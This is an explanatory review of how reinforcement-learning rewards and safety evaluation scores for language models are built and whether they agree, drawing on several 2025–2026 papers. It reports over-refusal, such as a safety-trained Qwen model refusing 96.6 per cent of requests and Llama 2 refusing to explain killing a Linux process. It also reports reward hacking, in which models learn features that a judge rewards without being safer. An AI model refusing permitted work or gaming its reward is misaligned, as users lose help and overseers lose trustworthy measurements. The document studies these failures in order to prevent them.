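# Training Rewards and Safety Evaluations: Whether, and How, the Two Should Agree

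## Training rewards, safety evaluations and four meanings of agreement

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then shape how the models answer in a stage called post-training. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the training reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Before release, developers also run separate safety tests, which produce an evaluation score. Both numbers approximate the intended standard, which nobody observes directly. This standard is roughly what careful people would conclude about an answer if they had time to examine it.

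Human raters used to supply most training rewards and safety evaluation scores. Other AI models now supply many of both because they are cheap and fast. A developer therefore has to decide whether the two should follow the same rules, come from the same scoring model, or be kept separate on purpose.

### One cycle of development

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) describe a small training run in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a pool of 12,000 prompts, of which 40 per cent were harmful requests and the rest were borderline or ordinary. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, and a judge, which is a model that scores another model's output, estimated the probability that an answer would help someone cause harm. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus that probability. On the other prompts, it was one minus the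 probability that the answer was a refusal, to discourage the model from refusing everything. Over 300 steps, the model wrote 76,800 answers.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm that turned rewards into changes to the model, compares each answer with the others the model gave to the same prompt. If eight answers earn 0.6 on average, training makes an answer that earned 0.9 more likely and one that earned 0.2 less likely. An older method, PPO, needs an extra "critic" model to predict the expected reward; *RSafe* (2025) notes that GRPO does not. When all eight answers earn the same reward, none is above or below the average, so they provide no training signal. Alibaba's Qwen team used a related algorithm for safety training and dropped every prompt on which eight trial answers were all safe or all unsafe, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

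Left alone, this process can carry a model a long way from its starting point and damage abilities that the reward ignores. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty. In the form that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give, training maximises

average reward − β × D(trained model ‖ starting model),

where D is the KL divergence: the average, over answers y that the trained model gives, of log P(y) − log Q(y), with P the trained model's probability for the answer and Q the starting model's. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the trained model favours answers that the starting model would almost never give. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. *Safety Instincts* (2025), which used a different reward, shows the trade. With β at 0.0001 the trained model withstood 99.7 per cent of attacks but lost 5.6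 points on a reasoning benchmark. With β at 0.01 it withstood 93.6 per cent.

Lee and colleagues then saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and tested each copy on prompts absent from training. Two public sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, each came with its own scoring model. Other sets contained harmless requests that look harmful, to test for over-refusal. Two further models served as reference judges, which score answers during training for measurement only and do not affect the reward. In a company, the last step would be to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or train it again. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how laboratories tune against some tests and hold others out, and adds that no laboratory discloses which are which. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how independent a published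 score is of training.

Several kinds of scorer can supply either a training reward or an evaluation score. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people marked one as better, and then scores new answers. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models at the time reached, at best, 60 to 75 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. A general language model can act as a judge when a developer prompts it to assess an answer. A guard classifier is trained specifically to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe; Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label for content whose harm depends on context. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights, that a judge checks against an answer. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, combines several rubric dimensions into one reward. In that work, fixed weights were at least as good for safety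 as weights that a judge generated for each task.

### What agreement could mean

A developer who doubts a safety result can look for a better metric, or can first check whether the metric and the training reward aim at the same thing. The hypothesis here is that consistency between training reward and evaluation score matters more than the choice of metric. Lambert and Calandra came close to this claim when they described reward model, trained model and evaluation as "numerically decoupled" and pointed out that practitioners assume a correlation between reward and evaluation that they have not proven. They did not rank consistency above the quality of the metric.

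Whether the claim is plausible depends on what "consistency" means, and the word has at least four possible meanings here. In an invented example, a developer trains an assistant to handle questions about medicines. The assistant should state the usual adult dose of a common painkiller, take care with a user who seems to be in distress, and refuse to help anyone poison a relative.

The reward and the safety evaluation have a shared standard when both use the same written safety rules. Suppose the rules behind the reward allow the assistant to quote the maximum dose printed on the package, but the safety evaluation counts any dose figure as unsafe. Training that works perfectly will then lower the safety score. Such mismatches are common. The Qwen team found that WildGuard, an open guard classifier, fitted the labels of one public dataset well but was too strict for another, because the datasets'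 builders had different thresholds for what counted as unsafe.

A shared judge is a narrower commitment, in which one scoring model supplies both the training reward and the evaluation score. Suppose that model is a guard classifier that passes any answer ending with advice to see a pharmacist. The assistant can learn to attach the advice to a dangerous dose, and the evaluation score will rise along with the reward even though the answers are no safer. Separate judges reduce this danger but do not remove it. The Qwen team kept its own classifier out of its safety evaluation, citing the risk of "metric hack", and used WildGuard and the large general model Qwen3-235B instead. Yet a version of Qwen3-235B had helped to label the classifier's training data. A developer has to measure two judges' error correlation, which is how often they make the same mistakes on the same answers, rather than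 infer it from their different names.

Training and evaluation share inputs when they use the same kinds of prompts and situations. The medicine assistant might train on short, plainly worded questions and then be tested on long conversations in which the user mentions after ten messages that the tablets are for someone else. Even if the rules and judge were identical, the reward would be a poor predictor of the score. Sharing a kind of input is different from reusing the same prompts, which would let the model pass the test by memorising answers. The Qwen team trained on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and tested on that collection's separate evaluation set. Lee and colleagues took some training prompts from the same collection but tested on other benchmarks and removed every overlap, so a good score in their set-up is stronger evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar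 requests.

A developer fixes the standard, the judge and the inputs before training starts, but agreement under optimisation is an outcome that only training reveals. Before training, the reward and a panel of pharmacists might rank a hundred sample answers almost identically. Three hundred steps later, the assistant may be writing long, soothing answers that give many warnings but few doses, which the reward ranks high and the pharmacists rank low. The early comparison was sound, but it covered answers the model no longer gives, so someone has to compare the rankings again on answers from later in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a simple version of this check as an exercise called a "reward–metric correlation audit".

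Formal distances can also measure how much two reward functions differ. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one, EPIC, which removes differences that cannot affect behaviour and then correlates what is left. A small EPIC distance limits how much the performance of two models can differ if each trains on one of the rewards. Such distances are most useful when some data include the true reward, which for safety would require expressing the intended standard in numbers.

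### The case for the claim and the case against

The argument for consistency is mostly that it helps developers diagnose problems. Suppose the medicine assistant's safety score falls after training. If the reward and the test apply the same rules to the same kinds of question, the developer can narrow the cause to a reward that misjudges answers or a fault in the optimisation. If they do not, the score could also have fallen because the test measures something training never aimed at. A more precise metric would not fix that mismatch.

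Lambert and Calandra saw this trouble among engineers who took a rising reward to mean an improving model. One of their examples is the chat version of Llama 2, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Each part of the training could look sound while the resulting model refused harmless requests. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper about AI systems that take actions, describes a gap in the test itself. It divides safe action into competence at the task, restraint (staying within the authority the user granted) and resistance to adversarial control. The prevailing refuse-or-comply metric leaves out restraint and combines competence and resistance into a single yes-or-no result. A developer could therefore fully succeed in training a model for restraint and see no change in the number of refusals.

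However, a training reward and a safety evaluation can agree and both be wrong. The Qwen team deliberately produced an example by training Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with a reward of one if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and zero otherwise. In the mode without visible reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5 to 99.7 per cent according to Qwen3-235B, and from 64.7 to 100 per cent according to WildGuard. The reward and the evaluations agreed closely, but the refusal rate had risen from 12.9 to 96.6 per cent. Measuring refusals exposed this fault, which closer agreement among the safety scores would not have done.

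The team then changed the reward. Unsafe answers could earn at most −10 and refusals at most −5, while a separate helpfulness model scored every other answer. Refusals dropped to 5.3 per cent, but the two evaluation judges now disagreed: WildGuard rated 98.1 per cent of the new model's answers safe, and Qwen3-235B only 86.5 per cent. The lower figure came from the judge related to the reward classifier, so that relation did not visibly inflate the score here. With the training held fixed, the choice of judge changed the result by more than eleven points, which is a problem for any strong form of the claim.

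Such failures follow a pattern known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Lambert quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before training, certain features of an answer go together with quality, so a scorer can rely on them. Once training rewards those features directly, the model can produce them without the quality. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that a reward based on matching keywords rose close to its maximum of 1.0 within the first six training steps, while the model's explanations did not really come to fit its labels.

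Wang and colleagues write the problem as a gap, Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is the true objective and r̃ is the reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the model towards answers that score high on r̃ but worse on r*. If we add an evaluation score e to this notation, agreement between the reward and the evaluation makes r̃ − e small. It doesn't limit r* − e, which also needs to be small for a developer to know whether the model is safe. Something other than r̃ and e, such as careful human review, has to tie e to r*.

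Overfitting and over-optimisation are easy to confuse. In overfitting, as Lambert explains, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. In over-optimisation, the model gets better at the measure, even on new examples, but the measure was never quite right. New prompts will expose overfitting, but they will not expose over-optimisation if the judge stays the same, because the judge will keep giving high marks to the same kind of bad answer. Researchers have fitted formulas to how the gap between the measure and actual quality grows with training.

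AI judges make the difficulty worse in one respect, which is that their errors are more likely to be biases than noise. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to make two signals disagree, but a bias that two judges share makes them agree, and a developer can easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. Wang and colleagues add that when the trained model and the judge adapt to each other over repeated rounds, they often end up with the same blind spots.

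### Reward models and evaluation metrics as one kind of object

Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) that people who build reward models and people who build evaluation metrics mostly do not read each other's work. The same kinds of scorer can do both jobs, since both rate the quality of generated text, though metrics tend to be specialised and reward models broad. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cite by keywords in titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10 per cent of citations went from one field to the other, while reward-model papers gave almost 40 per cent of theirs to their own field. Keyword matching is crude, but the publication venues of the cited papers also suggest that the two fields rarely cite each other.

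His survey covers how both fields design, train and test their scorers, and it finds the same faults in both, above all scores that follow superficial features of a text instead of its quality. It also distinguishes between accuracy at ranking two particular outputs (segment-level accuracy) and accuracy at ranking whole models (system-level accuracy). A scorer that is good at one is not always good at the other. This matters for the training cycle because GRPO relies on comparing answers to one prompt, while a release decision relies on comparing models. A judge may therefore do one of these jobs well and the other poorly, even if the standard stays the same.

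Gehrmann also ran two small experiments. The first used the hard part of a reward-model benchmark for translation, where the scorer must pick the translation that human raters preferred. He compared CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, with the two strongest language models on that benchmark. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
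|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

The old metric wins outright only from English to Chinese. It comes within a point of the lead from English to German and loses clearly in both directions into English. These results show that the benchmark's makers overlooked a useful baseline, but they don't show that metrics win in general.

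In the other experiment, Gehrmann asked language models whether a summary was attributable to its source article and compared their answers with human labels on 7,793 examples. A dedicated metric, which had the advantage of training on data from the same source, reached a correlation of 0.59 with the labels, while the best prompted model reached 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89 per cent of the time, whereas human raters agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time and no prompted model matched the human labels on more than 74 per cent. Noisy labels explain some of that difference, but it is also what one would expect if the two models, though built by different companies, make many of the same mistakes.

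Gehrmann recommends that researchers test new scorers on the benchmarks of both fields, agree on clear definitions, and share their methods for handling ties, checking calibration and collecting test data. But he argues against merging the fields or using a reward model in place of an evaluation metric, or vice versa, partly because of Goodhart's law and partly because a merged field could become a monoculture in which a few benchmarks determine what every model optimises. In the medicine example, he would want the developer's reward and safety test to use the same clear definition of a harmful answer, but would object if one classifier supplied both the reward and the test score. He did not train a model against the metric in either experiment, so his advice to keep reward models and metrics separate is based on argument and on earlier work about reward hacking.

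## How written safety rules become a reward and a score

Suppose the developer of the medicine assistant writes a rule about poisoning. Under the rule, the assistant may state the maximum dose printed on a package, but it must not give amounts, methods or disguises that would help someone poison another person. When it refuses, it should explain why and offer safe help. A user asks how many tablets would make a relative seriously ill without the relative noticing.

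Three possible answers illustrate how the rule is applied in training and evaluation. A plain refusal is "I can't help with that." A helpful refusal gives the reason and information on where to get help if things at home have become dangerous. A leaky refusal opens with an apology and then gives the amount at which liver damage begins. Most people who had read the rule would rank the helpful refusal first and the leaky one last. Training and evaluation both need a number for each answer, and developers have several ways to derive it from the rule.

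### Preference pairs and separate costs

The earliest of these methods never shows the rule to a machine. Annotators apply it when they mark the better of two answers, and the reward model learns from their choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, give it as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

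where r is the score. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)) over all pairs. If the model scores the helpful refusal two points above the leaky one, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer it 88 per cent of the time, and the loss on a pair where they did is 0.13. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69.

The pairwise training formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. The scores therefore rank answers without setting a threshold for acceptable ones, which a safety evaluation needs. When every sampled answer breaks the rule, one of them still scores highest, and training makes that answer more likely.

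Pairwise comparisons can also mix up helpfulness and harm. An annotator asked to choose the more helpful answer might pick the leaky refusal over the plain one because it contains more information. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) addresses this by collecting separate judgements of helpfulness and harm and training a model on each. The reward model r scores helpfulness, and the cost model c scores harm, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Ideally, training would maximise the average of r minus the same β-weighted KL penalty as before, subject to c ≤ 0 for every answer the model can give. Nobody can enforce a condition on every possible answer, so Safe RLHF and most of its successors only require the average cost to stay below a chosen limit. The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ while the average cost is over the limit.

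A limit on average cost lets safe answers offset unsafe ones, which the written rule does not allow. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. An evaluation that counts unsafe answers would give the same model a failure rate of 10 per cent. The training reward and the evaluation score disagree, even though both use the same cost model, because the reward uses the average cost and the score counts the answers above a threshold.

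Kim and colleagues return to the strict condition. In its exact solution, the trained model gives every unsafe answer zero probability, multiplies the starting model's probability of each safe answer by e^(r/β), and rescales the results to sum to one. Their method approaches this solution without a reward or cost model, by editing the preference pairs. A pair stays as it is if the preferred answer is safe. If only the other answer is safe, the two are swapped, and if both are unsafe, the pair is dropped. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the language model directly on the edited pairs. Their proof that this matches the strict problem assumes that the starting model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt. The proof also concerns the ideal optimum, which a finite training run may not reach. With this method, the written rule enters training only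 through the annotators' labels. There is no training judge, so a developer checking whether training and evaluation agree would have to compare those labels with the evaluation's verdicts.

### From the text of the rules to a checklist

Preference labels are awkward to update. If the developer changes the rule about package doses, annotators have to relabel the affected pairs. Between 2022 and 2024, three methods used the written rules more directly.

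In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle from a written list and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of new answers under one of the principles, and its choices replace human labels about harm. Developers train the reward model on these choices with the same pairwise loss, so the reward still has no cutoff between safe and unsafe answers.

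OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, split the rule into small propositions that are either true or false of an answer. For the poisoning rule these might be "gives a harmful amount", "explains the refusal" and "lectures the user". A language model estimates the probability p that each proposition holds, and the total reward is

helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Developers fit the weights w on example answers whose correct ranking they already know. A leaky refusal would lose points on the first proposition however polite it was. The weights also determine how much explanation makes up for a given amount of lecturing, which the original rule did not specify.

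Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published at the end of 2024 for its reasoning models, teaches a model the rules themselves. The model first answers prompts with the relevant rules in view and reasons about them explicitly. A judge that also has the rules picks out the good examples. Developers then fine-tune the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge that has the rules sets the reward from the final answer alone. OpenAI hid the reasoning from this judge to avoid training the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

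Safety-training systems published in 2026 build on all three. In a typical one, a large model writes criteria for each task, code or another model checks whether the response meets them, and GRPO trains on the weighted total.

*RUBAS*, for example, trains agents, which are models that act through software tools, and judges everything the agent does on the way to its answer. GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each task under four headings: tool-use safety, argument safety (what the agent passes to a tool), response safety and helpfulness. Each criterion is either met or not. Ordinary code checks nearly all of them, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool. Qwen3Guard checks only whether the answer amounts to a refusal. For each heading, the weighted share of criteria met, p, is converted to a score, r = 2p − 1. The reward is the weighted average of the four scores, with weights that depend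 on the type of task.

| Heading | Harmful tasks | Sensitive tasks | Benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

If the medicine assistant had a search tool, it might look up dangerous doses before refusing. If it failed every tool-use criterion and passed all the others, its reward would be (3.0 × −1 + 0.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 1) / 6.0 = 0, whereas an assistant that refused without searching would receive 1. An evaluation based only on the final message would give both the same score.

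Letting GPT-5.1 choose the weights for each task brought no clear benefit. Across three models, fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety and between 1.0 point lower and 0.8 points higher on utility. The 3.0-point gain came from only one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the reason to prefer fixed weights is mostly convenience. An evaluator can copy them from a published table more easily than it can reproduce a trade-off between safety and helpfulness that changes with every prompt.

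*RUBAS* also reports the effect of removing one heading at a time. Without response safety, Qwen3-8B's safety score fell 12.0 points to 72.1. Without argument safety, the safety score rose 6.2 points to 90.3, while the score for ordinary tool use fell 3.8 points. Taken at face value, the second result means that one part of the safety reward lowered the safety score. *RUBAS* suggests that a model without this supervision may look safer on the benchmarks while handling tool arguments less reliably. That is plausible, since an agent that accomplishes less has fewer chances to do harm, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

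Rubrics written by a model also need checking against people's judgment. For 200 tasks, people revised GPT-5.1's rubrics, mostly by making them stricter. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original and revised rubrics gave rewards that differed by 0.115 on average. The difference was smallest for harmful tasks (0.067) and largest for sensitive ones (0.186), where the rule has to separate legitimate from dangerous uses of the same tool. Rewards from Gemini 3 Pro's and a Qwen3.5 model's rubrics differed slightly more from those under the human revisions (0.127 and 0.136), but that comparison favours GPT-5.1 because people had started from its drafts. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks five times, the rewards differed between runs by 0.120 on average, about as much as they differed from those under the human revisions.

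### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the working can contain the dangerous amount even when the answer is a clean refusal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, therefore reward four things: reasoning that identifies the risk, content free of harm, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. GPT-4o grades each from 0 to 1, and the total on harmful prompts is

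R = R(reasoning) + α₁R(harmless) + α₂R(consistent) + α₃R(useful),

with every α set to 1 by default.

The judge prompts show how much a written rule leaves open. For harmlessness, the grader awards an answer 0.5 if it avoids the identified risk and keeps to general safety principles, and another 0.5 if it is also useful within those limits, so half of the harmlessness reward depends on helpfulness. The plain refusal would earn 0.5, the helpful refusal 1.0 and the leaky refusal nothing. Because the four parts are added together, the leaky refusal could still earn a full point out of four if the reasoning before it was sound. Under a separate prompt for harmless requests that look dangerous, the grader awards 0.2 for each of five criteria but sets the total to zero if the answer contains anything harmful.

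GPT-4o grades using both the general prompt and guidelines that a different model writes for each training prompt, such as the risks that good reasoning should notice or the safe advice that would be relevant. With these guidelines, GPT-4o's average error against human scores fell from 0.158 to 0.101, and that of a much smaller grader, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 0.279 to 0.201. A grader that scored one answer in five half a point too high or too low, and the rest correctly, would have an average error of 0.1. In a separate check, GPT-4o agreed with people on 90 per cent of judgements about reasoning, 94 per cent about answers, 91 per cent about consistency and 93 per cent about helpfulness. Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.78 to 0.87.

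Sun and colleagues tested the weights by giving one component four times the weight of the others. Training became less stable, and the final safety scores were lower than with equal weights. They also tested leaving components out. On WildJailbreak, the seven-billion-parameter model trained on the full reward withstood 98.4 per cent of attacks. It withstood 66.4 per cent without the harmlessness component, 89.6 per cent without the reasoning component and 93.2 per cent without the consistency component. Which parts of the rule the reward included mattered far more in this system than who set the weights did in *RUBAS*.

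### The same rule as an evaluation score

In an evaluation, someone first chooses the prompts. For the poisoning rule, these could be direct requests, requests framed as fiction, and innocent questions about doses. The trained model answers each prompt once or several times. A judge reads the answers under its own instructions, a threshold turns its output into a verdict, and the evaluator reports a rate. For harmful requests, the rate is either the share of safe answers, often called the defence rate, or its complement, the attack success rate. For harmless requests, it is the share the model refused.

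Each of these choices can change the result, including sampling, which is easy to overlook. Beyond Safe Answer, a benchmark that scores reasoning and answers separately, reports one figure for single samples and another that credits a prompt only if all of several samples pass. The second is closer to the situation of a user who can press "try again". On single samples, the large DeepSeek-R1 model gave safe answers 94.6 per cent of the time and reasoned correctly about the risk 38.0 per cent of the time. When all samples had to pass, the figures fell to 88.9 and 16.2 per cent.

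Sun and colleagues scored the answers in most of their safety tests with Llama Guard, Meta's guard classifier, instead of the judge they used in training. Their system therefore lets readers compare how the training reward and the safety score are calculated.

| Step | Training reward | Main safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule wording | Four aims, plus guidelines for each prompt | Llama Guard's fixed categories of harm |
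| Prompts | JailBreakHub, ALERT, WildGuardMix | StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Llama Guard |
| Scale | 0 to 1 for each aim, in steps | Safe or unsafe |
| Aggregation | Sum of four parts, compared with other answers to the same prompt | Share of answers labelled safe |
| Plain refusal | Half marks for harmlessness | Safe |
| Leaky refusal | No marks for harmlessness, but marks for sound reasoning | Unsafe, if the classifier catches the amount |

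Only one row of this table concerns which model does the judging. The others concern definitions, which is a reason to check first that the reward and the evaluation are consistent. The guidelines are a counterexample, because they brought the reward closer to human judgement but made its wording less like the evaluation's. Few developers would give up that accuracy to restore the match.

Refusals show how a difference in definitions affects training. Suppose the model responds to the poisoning request with three plain refusals and one helpful refusal, and the harmlessness grade alone decides the reward. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, so GRPO makes the plain refusals less likely. Llama Guard would classify all four answers as safe, giving a score of 100 per cent. Training therefore continues to change the model in a way the score cannot measure. Here the change is desirable, because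 under the rule a good refusal includes an explanation and safe help. If the grader had instead mistaken padding for usefulness, the score would not reveal that either.

Partial compliance causes a similar problem. For XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution, a language model sorts answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. To report a single rate, evaluators then have to count partial refusals as either compliance or refusal. Under the reward prompt for harmless requests that look dangerous, a response earns 0.2 for separating the safe parts of a request from the risky ones and 0.2 for explaining why the model could not address the risky parts. An assistant that just answered an innocent question about doses might earn neither, although a test of over-refusal would count its answer as a complete success.

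Thresholds can differ within a single publication. Kim and colleagues report two versions of a "harmless ratio". One counts answers whose cost is zero or below, and the other counts answers that score above five on a scale from 0 to 10. Both are reasonable readings of "harmless", but an answer could pass one threshold and fail the other, so the choice between them could affect a safety conclusion.

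The last step in producing a score is averaging across tests. *RUBAS* reports an average risk over four agent benchmarks, weighted equally. On Qwen3-8B, its rubric reward cut this average from 52.7 to 15.9, compared with 24.2 for a simple rule about refusing and calling tools, and 26.0 for a reward based on Qwen3Guard's verdict. On the larger Qwen3-14B, the averages were much closer, at 24.8 for the rubric, 26.4 for the simple rule and 27.7 for the Qwen3Guard reward. The rubric's 24.8 is the mean of 21.0, 0.0, 0.0 and 78.0. The 78.0 is the success rate of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the prompt. The simple rule scored 77.8 on that test, so a developer who cared mainly about that threat would see almost no difference between the two rewards.

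The conclusion an evaluator draws also depends on what the score covers. Sun and colleagues compared their four-part reward with ordinary GRPO that used a single judgement of whether the response was safe. At seven billion parameters, the four-part reward produced 98.9 per cent safe answers on Beyond Safe Answer and the simpler reward 98.8 per cent. On WildJailbreak, the simpler reward did slightly better, with 99.2 per cent against 98.4. But on reasoning, the four-part reward scored 77.9 per cent and the simpler one 27.3. An evaluator who looked only at the two answer scores would have concluded that the extra reward components achieved nothing.

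The evaluation judge also needs human checks, but these can be less informative than they look. Llama Guard agreed with people on 89.3 per cent of the untrained model's answers, with a κ of 0.79, and on 99.0 per cent of the answers after safety training. But people had labelled every answer in the second sample safe, so a classifier that always returned "safe" would have scored 100 per cent. The 99.0 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that Llama Guard would catch a leaky refusal from the trained model.

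### A reward model that takes the rules as input

Much of the mismatch in wording would disappear if the same model could apply the same text in training and in evaluation. Most guard classifiers can't do this, because they learn a fixed list of categories during training. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that instead takes the categories and their descriptions as input, along with a conversation and the assistant's last answer. It returns a label, safe or unsafe, and a reward between 0 and 1. A developer could paste in the poisoning rule, use the label in an evaluation and the reward in training, and edit the text later without retraining the model that applies it.

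To make the model respond to the text of the rules, Jiang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Meta kept real conversations and varied the rules around them. For each conversation, a reasoning model invented one new category that the answer would violate and one that it would not. Adding the first kind can turn a safe example into an unsafe one, and removing the category that an answer violates does the reverse. The researchers also wrote stricter and more lenient descriptions of the same category. One part of the training loss rewards the correct label. The other part compares one answer under two descriptions and is meant to teach the model to score the answer lower under the stricter one. This differs from the Bradley-Terry set-up, which compared two answers under one rule.

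Those descriptions were hard to write. When a language model loosened a rule step by step, the share of answers that a classifier flagged did not fall steadily. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept a pair of descriptions only if the classifier, using the stricter one, flagged nearly every answer that it flagged using the more lenient one, with a lower confidence bound above 95 per cent. They checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85. Two pipelines that share a rule can therefore judge answers differently if someone rephrases the rule for one of them.

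The finished model, which has eight billion parameters, did well on rules absent from its training. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of real violations that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts under unusual rules such as those of a film studio, the model scored 0.946, against 0.840 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.814 for the general model it was trained from. On DynaBench, it scored 0.758, against 0.131 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.734 for the general model. The small gap between the finished model and the general model on DynaBench shows that much of the ability to follow new rules was there before this training. Some DynaBench rule lists were too long for the model's input, so a search step first picked the twenty most relevant categories. Such a step adds another way for a reward and a score to end up applying different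 parts of the same document.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how far the supplied text governs the verdict. Under a strict rule, the model labelled 84.3 per cent of known violations unsafe. When they deleted the rule, the rate fell by only 12.5 points. When they replaced it with a rule that explicitly allowed the content, the rate fell by 70.8 points. The model had evidently kept common safety norms from its training and applied them where the text gave no rule. For the medicine assistant, deleting a ban on dose figures would probably not be enough, and the developer would have to write that package doses are allowed. Two judges with identical instructions may also differ considerably in the standards they apply, since each relies on its own training where the instructions have gaps.

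Jiang and colleagues then used the model as a training reward for Mistral-7B, multiplying its safety reward by a separate helpfulness reward. A harmful answer therefore gets almost no reward, even if it is helpful, and a plain refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. They compared three sources of the safety reward in five settings, including a publisher, a game developer and a public prosecutor. They scored the trained models on safety, helpfulness and a combined measure that also multiplies the two. With REINFORCE++, an online reinforcement learning method, using the configurable model as the safety reward gave the best combined score in every setting, but a lower safety score than using the general Llama model. For the publisher, the configurable model led to scores of 0.77 for safety, 4.75 for helpfulness and 3.60 combined, compared with 0.92, 3.80 and 3.48 for the Llama model.

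The paper attributes the higher safety scores to excessive caution, and the low helpfulness scores fit that explanation. Still, one reward ranks higher on the safety score and the other on the combined score. The combined score is the more consistent choice because it has the same multiplicative form as the reward, but the public prosecutor can't use that consistency to decide whether more helpful answers justify a drop in safety from 0.94 to 0.85.

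## How far safety conclusions depend on the metric

If consistency matters more than the choice of metric, changing only the metric should make little difference to what a developer concludes. Researchers can test this without any training reward by keeping a model, or even its answers, fixed and changing the benchmark, the judge or the wording of the rules. The results mostly count against the claim, though how strongly depends on what the developer wants to find out.

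### Errors of level and errors of ranking

A metric can be wrong about how safe each model is and still rank the models correctly. Suppose one judge finds that the medicine assistant answers 10 per cent of harmful requests unsafely and its successor 5 per cent, while a stricter judge finds 30 and 20 per cent. Both judges rank the successor as safer. If the stricter judge had instead found 20 per cent for the assistant and 30 per cent for its successor, the rankings would conflict, and the developer would have to decide which judge to trust.

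*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of models against prompts designed to get round their safeguards, gives error rates that show how this works. Its combination of judges passes 16.4 per cent of hazardous answers as safe and flags 37.9 per cent of safe answers as hazardous. If u is the true share of unsafe answers, the judges will flag a share of

0.836u + 0.379(1 − u) = 0.379 + 0.457u.

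A model that is unsafe 5 per cent of the time would score 40.2 per cent, and one that is unsafe 20 per cent of the time would score 47.0 per cent. Both scores are far too high, and the gap between them is less than half the true gap, but the models are still ranked correctly. The benchmark's documentation therefore warns against treating the rates as precise estimates, but describes the judges as stable enough to grade models against a fixed reference.

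The ranking is reliable only if the judges make errors at similar rates on both models. If they flagged 46 per cent of the first model's safe answers instead of 37.9 per cent, that model would score 47.9 per cent and appear more dangerous than the second. According to the documentation, errors may vary between systems and so may not cancel.

Errors in the level of a safety score mislead a developer who has a fixed release threshold, such as 2 per cent unsafe answers, or who compares the score with one that another laboratory obtained from a different judge. Errors in how models rank against each other do more damage during development, because most decisions there are choices between two versions of a model. Ranking errors are also harder to correct, because no single adjustment will fix a judge that is stricter with some models than with others. If the judge is equally strict with every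 model, a developer can check a sample by hand and adjust for it.

In the Qwen3Guard experiment described earlier, WildGuard and Qwen3-235B gave different safety scores to the starting model and the two trained versions but ranked them in the same order. Both rated the version that refused almost everything as the safest.

### The same models on different benchmarks

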